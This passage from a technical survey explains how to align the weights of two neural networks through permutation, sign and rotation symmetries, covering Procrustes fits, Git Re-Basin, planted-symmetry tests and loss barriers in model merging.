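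Models fine-tuned from the same base can avoid this difficulty because they start with the same coordinates and, as Sweeney found, largely keep them. Networks trained from different seeds have no such common starting point, so a method for matching them has to compare their weights or their activations. The result can depend on which of these it compares and how it scores a match.

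## How a symmetry search aligns two sets of weights

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the full lists of weights of two networks, A and B, and let $g\cdot\theta_B$ be B's weights after a symmetry $g$. A symmetry search usually minimises the squared distance between the two lists:

$$\min_g\ \lVert\theta_A - g\cdot\theta_B\rVert^2.$$

The search removes only differences that come from the choice of coordinates, so it cannot make the two networks behave more alike. The distance at the best $g$ found is one measure of the residual divergence, but it counts every weight equally, including weights that hardly affect the output.

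Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert\theta_A\rVert^2 + \lVert g\cdot\theta_B\rVert^2 - 2\,\langle\theta_A,\ g\cdot\theta_B\rangle,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Permutations, sign flips and rotations leave the first two terms unchanged, so the smallest distance goes with the largest inner product. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, used this form to align image classifiers by permutations alone.

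For a transformer with its gains folded, $g$ consists of one rotation $R$ of the residual stream, an order for the neurons of each feed-forward layer, an order for the heads of each attention layer, and the matrices $S$ and $T$ inside each head. If $S$ and $T$ are rotations, each part has an exact solution when the others are held fixed.

### Pairing neurons

Suppose that $R$ is known. After the symmetry, the two matrices of B's feed-forward layer are $PW_1^BR^\top$ and $RW_2^BP^\top$, and only the permutation $P$ is still open. Their inner product with A's matrices is

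$$\langle W_1^A,\ PW_1^BR^\top\rangle + \langle W_2^A,\ RW_2^BP^\top\rangle = \langle P, C\rangle,$$

$$C = W_1^AR\,(W_1^B)^\top + (W_2^A)^\top R\,W_2^B.$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ scores the pairing of A's neuron $i$ with B's neuron $j$. It compares their incoming and outgoing weights, all expressed in A's coordinates. The product $\langle P, C\rangle$ adds up one score per neuron, so finding the best $P$ is a linear assignment problem. If the neurons have biases, the score also includes the product of the two biases.

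Some units can also change sign. Sweeney handles this case for coordinates of the stream, scoring pairs by how their activations vary together. The task is to choose a pairing $\pi$ and signs $s_i$ that maximise

$$\sum_i s_i\,C_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

For any pairing $\pi$, the best $s_i$ is the sign of $C_{i,\pi(i)}$, which makes each term $|C_{i,\pi(i)}|$. Sign-marginalised matching therefore solves the assignment problem on absolute values, then takes the signs from the matched entries. This gives the exact optimum without trying all $2^d$ combinations of signs.

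Leaving out the absolute value causes systematic errors. Take two uncorrelated coordinates whose signs are both flipped in B, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct pairing scores −2 and the wrong one scores 0, so ordinary assignment chooses the wrong pairing. More data would not help. Sweeney proved that if the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two signs are negative, the share of correct pairs converges to the share of positive signs, which is about half when the signs are random.

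For gated neurons, whose gate weights keep their sign, the score for a pair is $C^{\text{gate}}_{ij} + |C^{\text{up}}_{ij} + C^{\text{down}}_{ij}|$.

### Rotating the residual stream

Now suppose that all the pairings are known and only $R$ is open. The rotation turns a writing matrix into $RW$ and the transpose of a reading matrix into $RV^\top$. One can therefore place all the writing matrices and all the transposed reading matrices side by side in one wide matrix $X$ for each network, with B's columns in the order that the pairings give. The problem becomes

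$$\min_R\ \lVert X^A - RX^B\rVert^2, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \max_R\ \langle R,\ X^A(X^B)^\top\rangle.$$

This is a Procrustes fit, and its solution takes a few lines to derive. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, give the same argument for attention heads. Let $X^A(X^B)^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_k \geq 0$. Then

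$$\langle R,\ U\Sigma V^\top\rangle = \operatorname{tr}(R^\top U\Sigma V^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,V^\top R^\top U) = \sum_k \sigma_k Q_{kk}, \qquad Q = V^\top R^\top U.$$

$Q$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. None of its entries exceeds 1, so the sum is at most $\sum_k\sigma_k$. The sum reaches this maximum when $Q = I$, which means $R = UV^\top$. If some singular values are zero, other rotations also reach the maximum.

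Both models use the same vocabulary, so their token embeddings are already paired. The search can therefore get a first estimate of $R$ by fitting it to the embeddings alone, before pairing any neurons.

Sweeney shows that linear assignment on the absolute values of a rotation matrix's entries finds the nearest signed permutation. The average absolute value of the $d$ selected entries lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if the rotation is already a signed permutation.

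### Pairing heads

Heads are harder to compare than neurons because each can have its own $S$ and $T$. Theus and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the QK product $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ and the OV product $N = W_OW_V$, which $S$ and $T$ leave unchanged. Their cost for pairing A's head $i$ with B's head $j$ is

$$\lVert M_i^A - RM_j^BR^\top\rVert^2 + \lVert N_i^A - RN_j^BR^\top\rVert^2,$$

and linear assignment then finds the cheapest pairing. In a model with rotary encoding, $M$ gives the scores only at distance zero between tokens, so this cost can miss differences at other distances.

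Comparing the four separate matrices requires a choice of $S$ and $T$. When $S$ is a rotation, queries and keys both turn by $S$, and Zhang and colleagues find the best one by a Procrustes fit. In the notation used here, it comes from the singular value decomposition of

$$W_Q^AR\,(W_Q^B)^\top + W_K^AR\,(W_K^B)^\top,$$

plus a similar term for the biases. $T$ follows in the same way from the value and output matrices. With rotary encoding, $S$ can only turn each coordinate plane by its own angle, and the problem splits into one small fit per plane.

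A head's queries can also grow while its keys shrink. Zhang and colleagues add this freedom as a single factor $a$, which multiplies B's queries and divides its keys. Let $Q_B$ and $K_B$ be B's query and key matrices after rotation, and $Q_A$ and $K_A$ be A's. Setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives

$$\lVert Q_B\rVert^2a^4 - \langle Q_B, Q_A\rangle\,a^3 + \langle K_B, K_A\rangle\,a - \lVert K_B\rVert^2 = 0,$$

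which has to be solved numerically. For the models they merged, $a$ was usually close to 1. ReLU neurons lead to the same equation, with incoming and outgoing weights in place of queries and keys.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, first pair the heads of the two models. For each possible pair, they add up the distances between the singular values of the query, key and value matrices. Rotations don't change singular values, so they can compute this total without knowing $R$ or $S$. They then reorder the coordinates within each pair. Some earlier methods treated all the heads of a layer as one large matrix and could combine rows from different heads. Rinaldi and colleagues call this head contamination, and it changes the function the model computes.

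Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input but not which input directions it acts on, so two heads that attend to unrelated things can look identical. Doubling a head's queries and halving its keys also changes the singular values used to compare heads, although the head still does the same thing. Comparing the singular values of $M$ and $N$ instead would avoid this second problem.

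### Why exact steps do not give an exact solution

Each step above assumes the results of the others. Pairing neurons requires $R$, but fitting $R$ to all the weights requires the neuron pairs. In a fully connected network without a residual stream, the dependence runs from layer to layer. The weights between two hidden layers contribute

$$\langle W_2^A,\ P_2W_2^BP_1^\top\rangle$$

to the score, and this term contains two unknown permutations.

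Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best permutations is NP-hard once a network has at least two hidden layers, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Their proof starts from quadratic assignment, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The task is to find the permutation $P$ that minimises $\langle PYP^\top, Z\rangle$ for two given $d \times d$ matrices $Y$ and $Z$. A typical use is assigning factories to sites so that goods travel as little as possible.

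An alignment problem allows two different permutations, $P$ and $Q$. To force them to be equal, the proof replaces $Y$ with $Y + \lambda I$ and $Z$ with $Z - \lambda I$. The objective becomes

$$\langle P(Y+\lambda I)Q^\top,\ Z-\lambda I\rangle,$$

which contains the term $-\lambda^2\operatorname{tr}(PQ^\top)$. This term is lowest when $P = Q$. If $\lambda$ is more than $5d$ times the largest absolute entry of $Y$ and $Z$, it outweighs all the other terms together, so the best solution has $P = Q$ and also solves the original problem. Changing the sign of one matrix turns this minimisation into the maximisation used for alignment. Any fast method for alignment would therefore solve quadratic assignment too.

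The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to align than the matrices in the proof. The structure of transformers also helps, because once $R$ is fixed, each layer's alignment problem can be solved exactly and independently of the others. The hard part is finding $R$ and the pairings together.

Git Re-Basin uses coordinate descent, which improves one part of the solution at a time. It starts with B's neurons in their original order. It then goes through the hidden layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for each with the other permutations fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. The procedure must end because every change raises the score and the number of permutation combinations is finite. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, the procedure took three seconds.

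With rotations there are infinitely many candidates, so this argument no longer applies. The distance still never increases and cannot fall below zero, so it converges. In practice, the search stops when a full round barely reduces the distance.

Repeated rounds matter because a layer's best pairing can depend on later layers. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example in which the first layer's weights match slightly better under the wrong pairing, while later weights match much better under the right one. A single pass through the layers that compares only incoming weights keeps the wrong pairing. When they limited Git Re-Basin to one round on large image classifiers, the accuracy of the averaged network fell from 51% to about 7%.

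### A search that gets stuck

Coordinate descent can stop at a solution that no single step improves, even though changing two parts at once would. Two small networks with two hidden layers show how this happens:

$$f_E(x) = 1\cdot\text{ReLU}(3\,\text{ReLU}(1x)) + 2\cdot\text{ReLU}(2\,\text{ReLU}(2x)),$$
$$f_F(x) = 2\cdot\text{ReLU}(2\,\text{ReLU}(2x)) + 1\cdot\text{ReLU}(3\,\text{ReLU}(1x)).$$

Both output $11x$ for positive $x$. F is simply E with the neurons of both hidden layers swapped. Written as matrices, E has incoming weights (1, 2), outgoing weights (1, 2), and middle weights 3 and 2 on the diagonal with zeros elsewhere. F has (2, 1), (2, 1), and 2 and 3 on the diagonal. Ignoring rescaling, there are four ways to align F with E:

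| Layers of F swapped | Incoming score | Middle score | Outgoing score | Total | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| First only | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 28 |
| Second only | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 28 |
| Both | 5 | 13 | 5 | 23 | 0 |

Git Re-Basin starts with neither layer swapped. Swapping only one layer lowers the score from 20 to 9, because F's middle weights then line up with zeros in E. The algorithm therefore stops immediately, leaving a squared distance of 6 between two networks that are identical up to reordering.

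If the search instead starts with F's first layer swapped, the result depends on which layer it updates next. If it updates the second layer, it compares totals of 9 and 23, swaps that layer too, and finds the perfect match. If it updates the first layer, it compares totals of 9 and 20, undoes the swap, and gets stuck again.

The failed alignment would also mislead anyone who used it to compare mechanisms. It pairs the two neurons that contribute $3x$ to E's output with the two that contribute $8x$ to F's. Ablating the paired neurons would have very different effects in E and F, which would look like evidence that they use different mechanisms.

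### Searching from many starts

A multi-start symmetry search repeats the alternating procedure from different starting points and keeps the best result. One version for a transformer without rotary encoding or grouped queries is:

1. Fold the gains of both networks into their weights. Choose the number of starts $K$, a tolerance $\tau$ and a maximum number of rounds.
2. For each start $k$, choose a rotation $R$. Use the identity for the first start, the fit to the token embeddings for the second, and random rotations for the rest.
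3. With $R$ fixed, find the best rotations $S$ and $T$ for every possible pair of heads in each attention layer. Record the squared distance that remains for each pair, and pair the heads by linear assignment.
4. With $R$ fixed, pair the neurons of each feed-forward layer by linear assignment.
5. With all pairings and all $S$ and $T$ fixed, update $R$ by a Procrustes fit.
6. Compute the total squared distance $E_k$. If it fell by more than $\tau$ and rounds remain, go back to line 3. Otherwise store $E_k$ and the symmetry $g_k$.
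7. After the last start, select the $g_k$ with the smallest $E_k$, and check that $g_k\cdot\theta_B$ still gives B's outputs.
8. Report all the values $E_1, \dots, E_K$ along with the best one.

Line 3 could use the objective based on QK and OV products, which takes less compute. But that step would then minimise a different quantity, and the total distance could rise from one round to the next. The choice of starting points also matters, because a random rotation of a 512-dimensional stream has almost nothing in common with the right one, so the first neuron pairs it produces are close to random.

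If the starts end at clearly different distances, the worse ones did not find the global optimum. The best one may not have found it either, since its distance is only an upper bound on the smallest possible distance. Even if all the starts agree, they may have missed it. In the example of E and F, half of all runs with a random start and update order succeed, so at least one of ten runs would almost certainly succeed. But if only one start in a thousand led to the best alignment, 32 independent starts would all miss it about 97% of the time. With 95% confidence, 32 identical results rule out a better solution only if more than about 9% of starts would reach it.

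Searches from different starts may also fail in the same way. McCann aligned small transformers from 32 starts per pair, varying the order of the heads and whether the search rotated the residual stream. All the starts ended with a largest error per matrix between 0.49 and 0.58, but refining the rotation further reduced this to between 0.26 and 0.30. McCann still concludes that the remaining difference is real rather than the result of an inadequate search. The agreement between starts cannot support that conclusion, because they had all stopped well short of the best rotation.

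A lower bound would be more informative. Rotating or reordering the rows and columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, and two matrices are at least as far apart as their sorted lists of singular values. The squared distances between these lists, summed over all matrices using the pairing of heads that minimizes the sum, give a total that no alignment by rotations and permutations can go below. If the best run comes close to this bound, more searching is pointless, but a large gap doesn't show whether a better alignment exists.

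### Other ways to align networks

Other methods change what the search compares, which transformations it allows, or how it looks for the best one.

| Method | Data needed | What it optimises | Does B keep its function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matching | None | Distance between weights | Yes |
| Activation matching | Inputs without labels | Distance between activations | Yes |
| Soft matching | None for weights, inputs for activations, training data for loss | Matching cost or task loss | Usually not |
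| Cayley refinement | None for weights, inputs for activations | Any smooth function of the rotation | Yes |
| Matching from task loss | Training data | Loss of a mixture of the two networks | Yes |
| Trained alignment network | Many trained networks of one design | Accuracy on known alignments and a loss on other pairs | Yes |

**Activation matching** runs both networks on the same inputs. If the rows of $Z^A$ and $Z^B$ hold the activations of a layer's neurons, the best permutation maximises $\langle P, Z^A(Z^B)^\top\rangle$. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that each layer is a separate assignment problem, so the search doesn't need to alternate between layers and can't get stuck in a local optimum. For residual stream activations, a Procrustes fit finds the best orthogonal matrix instead of a permutation. The result depends on the inputs. If a neuron is never active on them, its row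 is zero and its match is arbitrary.

**Soft matching** lets one neuron correspond partly to several others. It replaces the permutation with a doubly stochastic matrix, which has non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. Methods based on optimal transport treat each neuron as a quantity of material and look for the plan that moves B's neurons onto A's with the least total mismatch. If all the quantities are equal and the objective has no other terms, some permutation is optimal, but adding an entropy term spreads each neuron over several partners.

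The Sinkhorn algorithm turns a table of positive scores into such a matrix by rescaling its rows to add up to 1, then its columns, and repeating. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{converges to}\quad \begin{pmatrix}2/3 & 1/3\\ 1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

These operations are smooth, so one can also adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Soft matching can find correspondences that permutations miss. For example, averaging the two copies of the duplicated neuron in network D from the first section turns D exactly into C. This preserves the function only because the copies have the same incoming weights. Averaging different neurons generally changes what the network computes, and Theus and colleagues found that their softly matched networks usually no longer computed their original function. A small remaining distance may therefore only mean that the method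 changed B.

**Cayley refinement** improves a rotation by gradient descent. Ordinary gradient steps on the entries of $R$ would soon make it something other than a rotation. The Cayley transform avoids this by writing

$$R = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}, \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

Every such $A$ gives an orthogonal $R$, so a search can vary the entries of $A$ above the diagonal freely. In two dimensions, a single number $t$ describes $A$, and $R$ rotates the plane by $2\arctan t$, so $t = 0$ gives no rotation and $t = 1$ gives a quarter turn. The transform cannot produce reflections, and a half turn would require an infinite $t$. A search can avoid both limits by starting from a Procrustes fit and using the transform only to correct it.

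If everything else stays fixed, no refinement can improve on the Procrustes fit for the total that the fit minimises. Gradient descent helps with objectives that have no such exact solution. McCann, for example, combined two errors:

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{weight error} + \lambda\cdot\text{activation error},$$

and varied $\lambda$ to test whether one rotation could align both weights and activations.

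**Matching from task loss** chooses the symmetry whose mixture with A performs best. Git Re-Basin includes a version for permutations, which minimises the loss of the average of A and the permuted B. Theus and colleagues extended it to transformers. They keep one unrestricted matrix for each permutation and one for the rotation, set these by weight matching, and then repeat five steps:

1. Replace each unrestricted matrix with the nearest permutation, by linear assignment, or the nearest rotation, by singular value decomposition.
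2. Apply the resulting symmetry to B.
3. Draw a number $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and form the mixture $\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,g\cdot\theta_B$.
4. Measure the mixture's loss on a batch of training data.
5. Update the unrestricted matrices by gradient descent.

Rounding to the nearest permutation has no useful gradient, because a small change in the matrix usually doesn't change the nearest permutation. Step 5 therefore passes the gradient through as if the rounding had not happened, using a technique called a straight-through estimator, which is not needed for the rotation.

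The starting point matters here too. When Theus and colleagues began with weight matching, one or two passes through the training data removed the mixtures' excess loss, but without it some excess loss remained after 15 passes. The training barely changed the permutations that weight matching had found and mainly corrected the rotation, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees. This suggests that the pairings were already good for both weight distance and loss, but that the rotation closest in weights was not the best one for the loss. The method never compares paired components directly, so a low loss does not establish that they perform the same function.

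**Trained alignment networks** predict the alignment instead of searching for it. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2024) introduces Deep-Align, which takes the weights of two networks as input. It uses the same encoder to compute features for every neuron in both networks, scores each possible pairing by the similarity of the two neurons' features, and converts the scores into permutations. By design, reordering the neurons of either input network reorders the predicted permutations in the same way, and swapping the two networks inverts them.

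Such a network needs training examples with correct answers, which are hard to obtain for separately trained networks. Navon and colleagues create examples by randomly permuting a trained network's neurons and adding noise to its weights. They also train on ordinary pairs whose best alignment is unknown. They proved that Deep-Align finds the correct alignment when one with zero distance exists, as it does for E and F. Networks trained from different seeds never match that closely, so the guarantee does not cover them. For such pairs, another method can start from Deep-Align's prediction. Navon and colleagues found that this produced better alignments in less time, although they tested fully connected and convolutional networks, not transformers.

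## Tests in which the correct alignment is known

An alignment search is hard to judge on separately trained networks because the correct alignment is unknown. In a planted test, the tester copies a trained network, applies a random symmetry to the copy, and records that symmetry. The tester then runs the search on the two networks and compares its result with the recorded symmetry. The correct alignment makes the networks match exactly, apart from rounding, so any difference beyond rounding is the search's error.

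Success in such a test shows that a method can find an exact alignment when one exists. Because the tester built the alignment into the networks, it doesn't show that networks trained from different seeds have one.

### Recovering a planted symmetry

Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, ran planted tests on small fully connected networks with two, four or eight hidden layers. Some had random weights and others had learned to approximate a polynomial. In each of nine settings, the researchers paired 50 networks with randomly permuted copies. Git Re-Basin's weight matching, which updates one layer at a time, failed to recover the exact permutation for at least some networks in seven of the settings, though it usually misplaced only a few neurons. A gradient-based search that used the Sinkhorn algorithm and adjusted all layers together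 recovered every permutation. Weight matching had therefore stopped at an imperfect match when a perfect one existed, as in the example of networks E and F.

Sweeney ran the test on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. These models use RMSNorm, which allows coordinates of the residual stream to change sign as well as position. Sweeney applied a random signed permutation, called a relabelling below, to the stream in a copy of each model. Sweeney then ran 30 short texts through the original and the copy and matched coordinates by the correlation of their activations at one layer.

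| Model | Positions recovered, ignoring signs | Positions recovered, allowing for signs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.5% | 100% |

The sign-aware method also recovered every sign. The other method was limited by the one-half ceiling described in the previous section, because a coordinate whose sign has flipped has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, and a method that maximises total correlation avoids that match. The proof of the ceiling assumes uncorrelated coordinates, but the results for real models are within one percentage point of the ceiling.

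Recovering a planted relabelling takes very little text. On TinyLlama, 22 tokens were enough to match all 2,048 coordinates, because each coordinate takes the same 22 values in both copies, apart from the sign, and those values identify it. Matching models that differ in more than their labels takes far more text. Sweeney compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a descendant that had received further training on mathematics, using a fit from 36,010 tokens as the reference. A fit from 39 tokens agreed with the reference on 5.7% of coordinates, and one from 27,044 tokens agreed on 93.6%.

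These recoveries test only part of a full symmetry search. The same signed permutation applies to the stream at every layer, so solving one assignment problem recovers it. The copies also kept their neurons and heads in the original order. The search therefore never had to alternate between interdependent choices, which is where local optima arise.

### Moving an adapter between copies

An adapter is a small trained update added to a model's fixed weights to teach it a task. Sweeney trained one on Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then relabelled the underlying model and moved the adapter to the relabelled copy. Sweeney did the same with TinyLlama in a second experiment.

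| Adapter on the relabelled copy | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Correct permutation, no signs | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Correct permutation and signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Original adapter on the original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |

The difference between 0.944 and 0.945 is one example out of 872. The Qwen adapter was useless without the signs, even though every entry was in the right position.

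The size of the error explains why. Let $\Delta W$ be the adapter's update to one matrix. Where the sign is wrong, an entry $w$ arrives as $-w$, which gives a squared error of $4w^2$. With random signs this happens to half the coordinates on average, so the expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 4\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2 = 2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2.$$

Omitting the adapter gives an error of only $\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$. Copying it unchanged also gives $2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$ on average, because with random signs the copied and correct updates have an expected inner product of zero. The two methods with error $2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$ are therefore equally bad by this measure, and in practice each did better than the other on one of the two models.

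Relabelling also changes explanations that name particular coordinates. In four language models, Sweeney used gradients and activations to list the ten stream coordinates with the largest estimated influence on the output. The lists from before and after relabelling shared no coordinate numbers, although the outputs agreed to within rounding. Mapping the numbers back to the original labels recovered all ten coordinates. Two researchers studying the same network under different labels could therefore seem to have found different mechanisms.

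### Averaging the copies

Another way to test an alignment is to average the two networks' weights in varying proportions and measure the loss. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' own losses. Sweeney relabelled Llama-2-7B, trained the relabelled copy on computer code for 50 steps, and measured the barrier between it and the original. The barrier was 6.14 without alignment, 7.69 with the correct permutation alone, and 0.00 with the correct permutation and signs.

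A two-coordinate example from the same paper shows that a partly correct alignment can be worse than none. A linear network copies two inputs to two outputs through a hidden layer of two neurons. In the relabelled version, the neurons are swapped and one has its sign flipped. Averaging the two versions without alignment gives a network that outputs half of each input. For the input (1, 1), it outputs (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. Undoing the swap but not the flip averages one neuron's weights with their negatives, which sets them to zero. The output is then (1, 0), with a squared error of 1.

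Aligning by permutation alone is not always much worse than not aligning at all. With TinyLlama and no further training, the barrier was 6.36 without alignment and 6.47 with the permutation alone. Including signs again reduced it to zero.

A harder version of the test uses two models that compute different functions. Sweeney fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on news topics for 250 steps and another on Yelp reviews for 150 steps. Both copies kept the coordinates of their shared base, and their plain average classified 91.2% of news articles correctly. After Sweeney relabelled one of them, the average scored 27.0%, close to chance for four topics. Aligning them with a permutation fitted to the activations gave 24.9%, while a fit that included signs restored the score to 91.3%. Sign-aware matching can therefore work despite the differences that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning produce.

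### Following coordinates through fine-tuning

Longer training makes the final models harder to match. Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets (encyclopedia text, code and mathematics) with three seeds each, for nine runs per model. Each run started from the same base model, with its own recorded relabelling of the coordinates. The task was to recover the map between the coordinates of two finished runs, for 18 pairs per model.

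One method matches the two final models directly. Another matches each saved version of a model to the next, two training steps later, and multiplies the resulting maps. If $G^{(a)}$ and $G^{(b)}$ are the products for runs $a$ and $b$, both starting from the base, then the map between the finished runs is

$$G_{a\to b} = \big(G^{(a)}\big)^{-1}G^{(b)}.$$

For runs of 1,500 steps, this takes 1,502 separate fits. A third method finds the relabelling at step 0, where matching recovers it perfectly, and keeps it for the later steps.

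| Method | Qwen, 200 steps | Qwen, 1,500 steps | Llama, 200 steps | Llama, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the final models directly | 61.3% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 70.3% |
| Compose small steps | 96.2% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 66.9% |
| Keep the initial map | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Keeping the initial map scores 100% because nobody relabels the model again during training, so the recorded answer never changes. Training with AdamW, the usual method, also preserves signed permutations. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Flipping a weight's sign flips the sign of the first average and does not change the second, so a relabelled run matches the original run in different coordinates, apart from rounding.

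Some symmetries do not survive further training. Doubling a query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the function unchanged, but AdamW still takes steps of about the same size in each matrix as before. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that a model and its rescaled copy generally drift apart under standard training methods. In a model with 124 million parameters, such rescalings barely changed the loss when training resumed, but they raised the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.78. A planted test that includes further training is therefore easiest to interpret when the optimiser preserves the planted symmetry.

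The recorded answer also follows a coordinate's position rather than its role, so if two coordinates exchanged roles during fine-tuning, a method that tracked roles would be scored as wrong. There is little sign of such exchanges in public models. Matching paired 96.2% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's coordinates with the same position in the mathematics model derived from it, and did so for all coordinates in several other model families, though Sweeney notes that no theorem guarantees this.

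Composing small steps works well on Qwen because nearly every single-step fit is exact (6,728 of 6,750). But one bad fit introduces errors into every later product, and a map between two runs contains the errors from both. Within single runs, the method recovered 95.3% of stream coordinates on average. Composing the maps from two such runs would give about 91%, close to the measured figure. Feed-forward neurons were harder to follow, with recovery within a run averaging 72.6% and falling to 13.3% in the worst case.

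On Llama, composition was nearly 18 points ahead of direct matching at 200 steps but 3.4 points behind at 1,500. In the worst run, recovery fell from 82.8% to 0.29%. Sweeney traced the collapse to two fits, between steps 308 and 310 and between steps 314 and 316, which misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates, respectively. Of the 592 fits that followed, 587 were exact, but multiplying a scrambled map by correct ones doesn't unscramble it. The other eight runs averaged about 92%, so this one run accounts for much of the reversal.

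Direct matching may have scored low largely because these experiments used only about 500 tokens per fit. For one pair of Qwen runs after 200 steps, it recovered 41% of coordinates from 270 tokens but 99.4% from 7,873. When Sweeney gave both methods the same total number of activations on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, both recovered more than 96% and neither was consistently better. Composition is thus useful when text is scarce and intermediate versions are available, but its lead on Qwen doesn't show that the final models are hard to match.

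### Fits without a planted relabelling

About half the signs in a random relabelling are negative, but a fit with many negative signs is not evidence that two networks differ by such a relabelling. Sweeney tested this inference by shuffling the tokens so that the compared activations no longer came from the same places in the text, which destroys any real correspondence. Over 12 refits, 49.7% of the fitted signs were still negative, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This happens because linear assignment gives every coordinate a partner even if no good one exists, and a chance correlation is as likely to be negative as positive.

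Spurious signs also appear between closely related models. When Sweeney compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mathematics model derived from it, 47.3% of the signs were negative in the fit from 39 tokens, but 4.8% were negative in the fit from 36,010. In a separate check, a fit to one set of texts gave 29 coordinates a negative sign, but none of them kept the same partner and sign across all four sets. A sign flip is more credible if it recurs on different kinds of text and if changing the paired coordinates in opposite directions has similar effects on the two models' outputs.

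Perfect recovery on relabelled copies is weak evidence that a method can align networks with separate origins. Between separately pretrained Qwen models, Sweeney found no signed permutation that fitted the whole stream. Relabelled copies can still help to interpret such a failure. McCann's search between seeds never came close to its pass mark, which was a largest error of 0.001 per matrix. If the same search brought a randomly rotated and reordered copy of one network below that mark, an inadequate search would be a less likely explanation for the difference between seeds.

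However, exact copies may be much easier to align than separately trained networks. A stricter control would add noise to the copy's weights, as Navon and colleagues did to make training examples, and increase it until the copy was as far from the original as separately trained networks are from each other. Even then, random noise may obscure the correct alignment less than the differences produced by training do.

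## Loss along the line between aligned networks

Nobody knows the correct alignment of two separately trained networks, so researchers usually judge an alignment by how well mixtures of the two perform. A mixture takes a share $\lambda$ of every weight from network A and the rest from the aligned network B. As a formula, the loss barrier from the previous section is

$$\text{Barrier}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

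Here $L$ is the average loss on a chosen dataset. The bracket is zero at both ends of the line, so the barrier is never negative. In practice, researchers measure the loss at a limited number of mixtures, such as the 25 evenly spaced ones that Tran and colleagues used. They call the two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero.

The two-neuron networks A and B from the first section both output 2 at $x=1$ and 3 at $x=-1$. The loss is the squared error averaged over these two inputs, so both networks have zero loss. The loss along the line between them peaks at the midpoint, where the outputs are 3.625 and 0, and the barrier is $(1.625^2+3^2)/2\approx 5.82$. A network that always outputs zero is only slightly worse, with a loss of 6.5. Undoing the swap of the neurons lowers the barrier to 0.03, and undoing the rescaling as well removes it.

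The barrier became the usual test of alignment partly because it can be measured without knowing the correct alignment. Unlike weight distance, it also reflects how much each difference between the weights affects the loss. A low barrier is also useful in itself because it lets people merge two models into one of the same size without retraining.

### History: permutations in image networks

By 2018, researchers had found that curved paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, although the loss on the straight line between them is usually high. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that this barrier will usually disappear between two networks trained by stochastic gradient descent if the neurons of one are permuted correctly. All such solutions would then lie in a single region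 of low loss, up to permutation. Theus and colleagues note that formal proofs of the conjecture have been hard to find.

Git Re-Basin gave the conjecture its best-known support a year later. Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero barrier between separately trained ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The result depended on using LayerNorm instead of the usual batch normalisation and on making the networks much wider than standard ones. Barriers were higher early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions, not found by training, whose barrier no permutation removes, and argued from this that low barriers come from the kind of solutions that stochastic gradient descent tends to find.

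Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found one reason for the remaining barriers in *REPAIR*. Even well-matched neurons are not perfectly correlated, so averaging them makes their activations vary less. If two paired neurons have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2,$$

which is $0.7\sigma^2$ for a correlation of 0.4. The loss of variance builds up from layer to layer, until the deepest layers receive almost the same signal for every input. Jordan and colleagues restored the variance by rescaling each neuron of the averaged network. This lowered the barrier by 74% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

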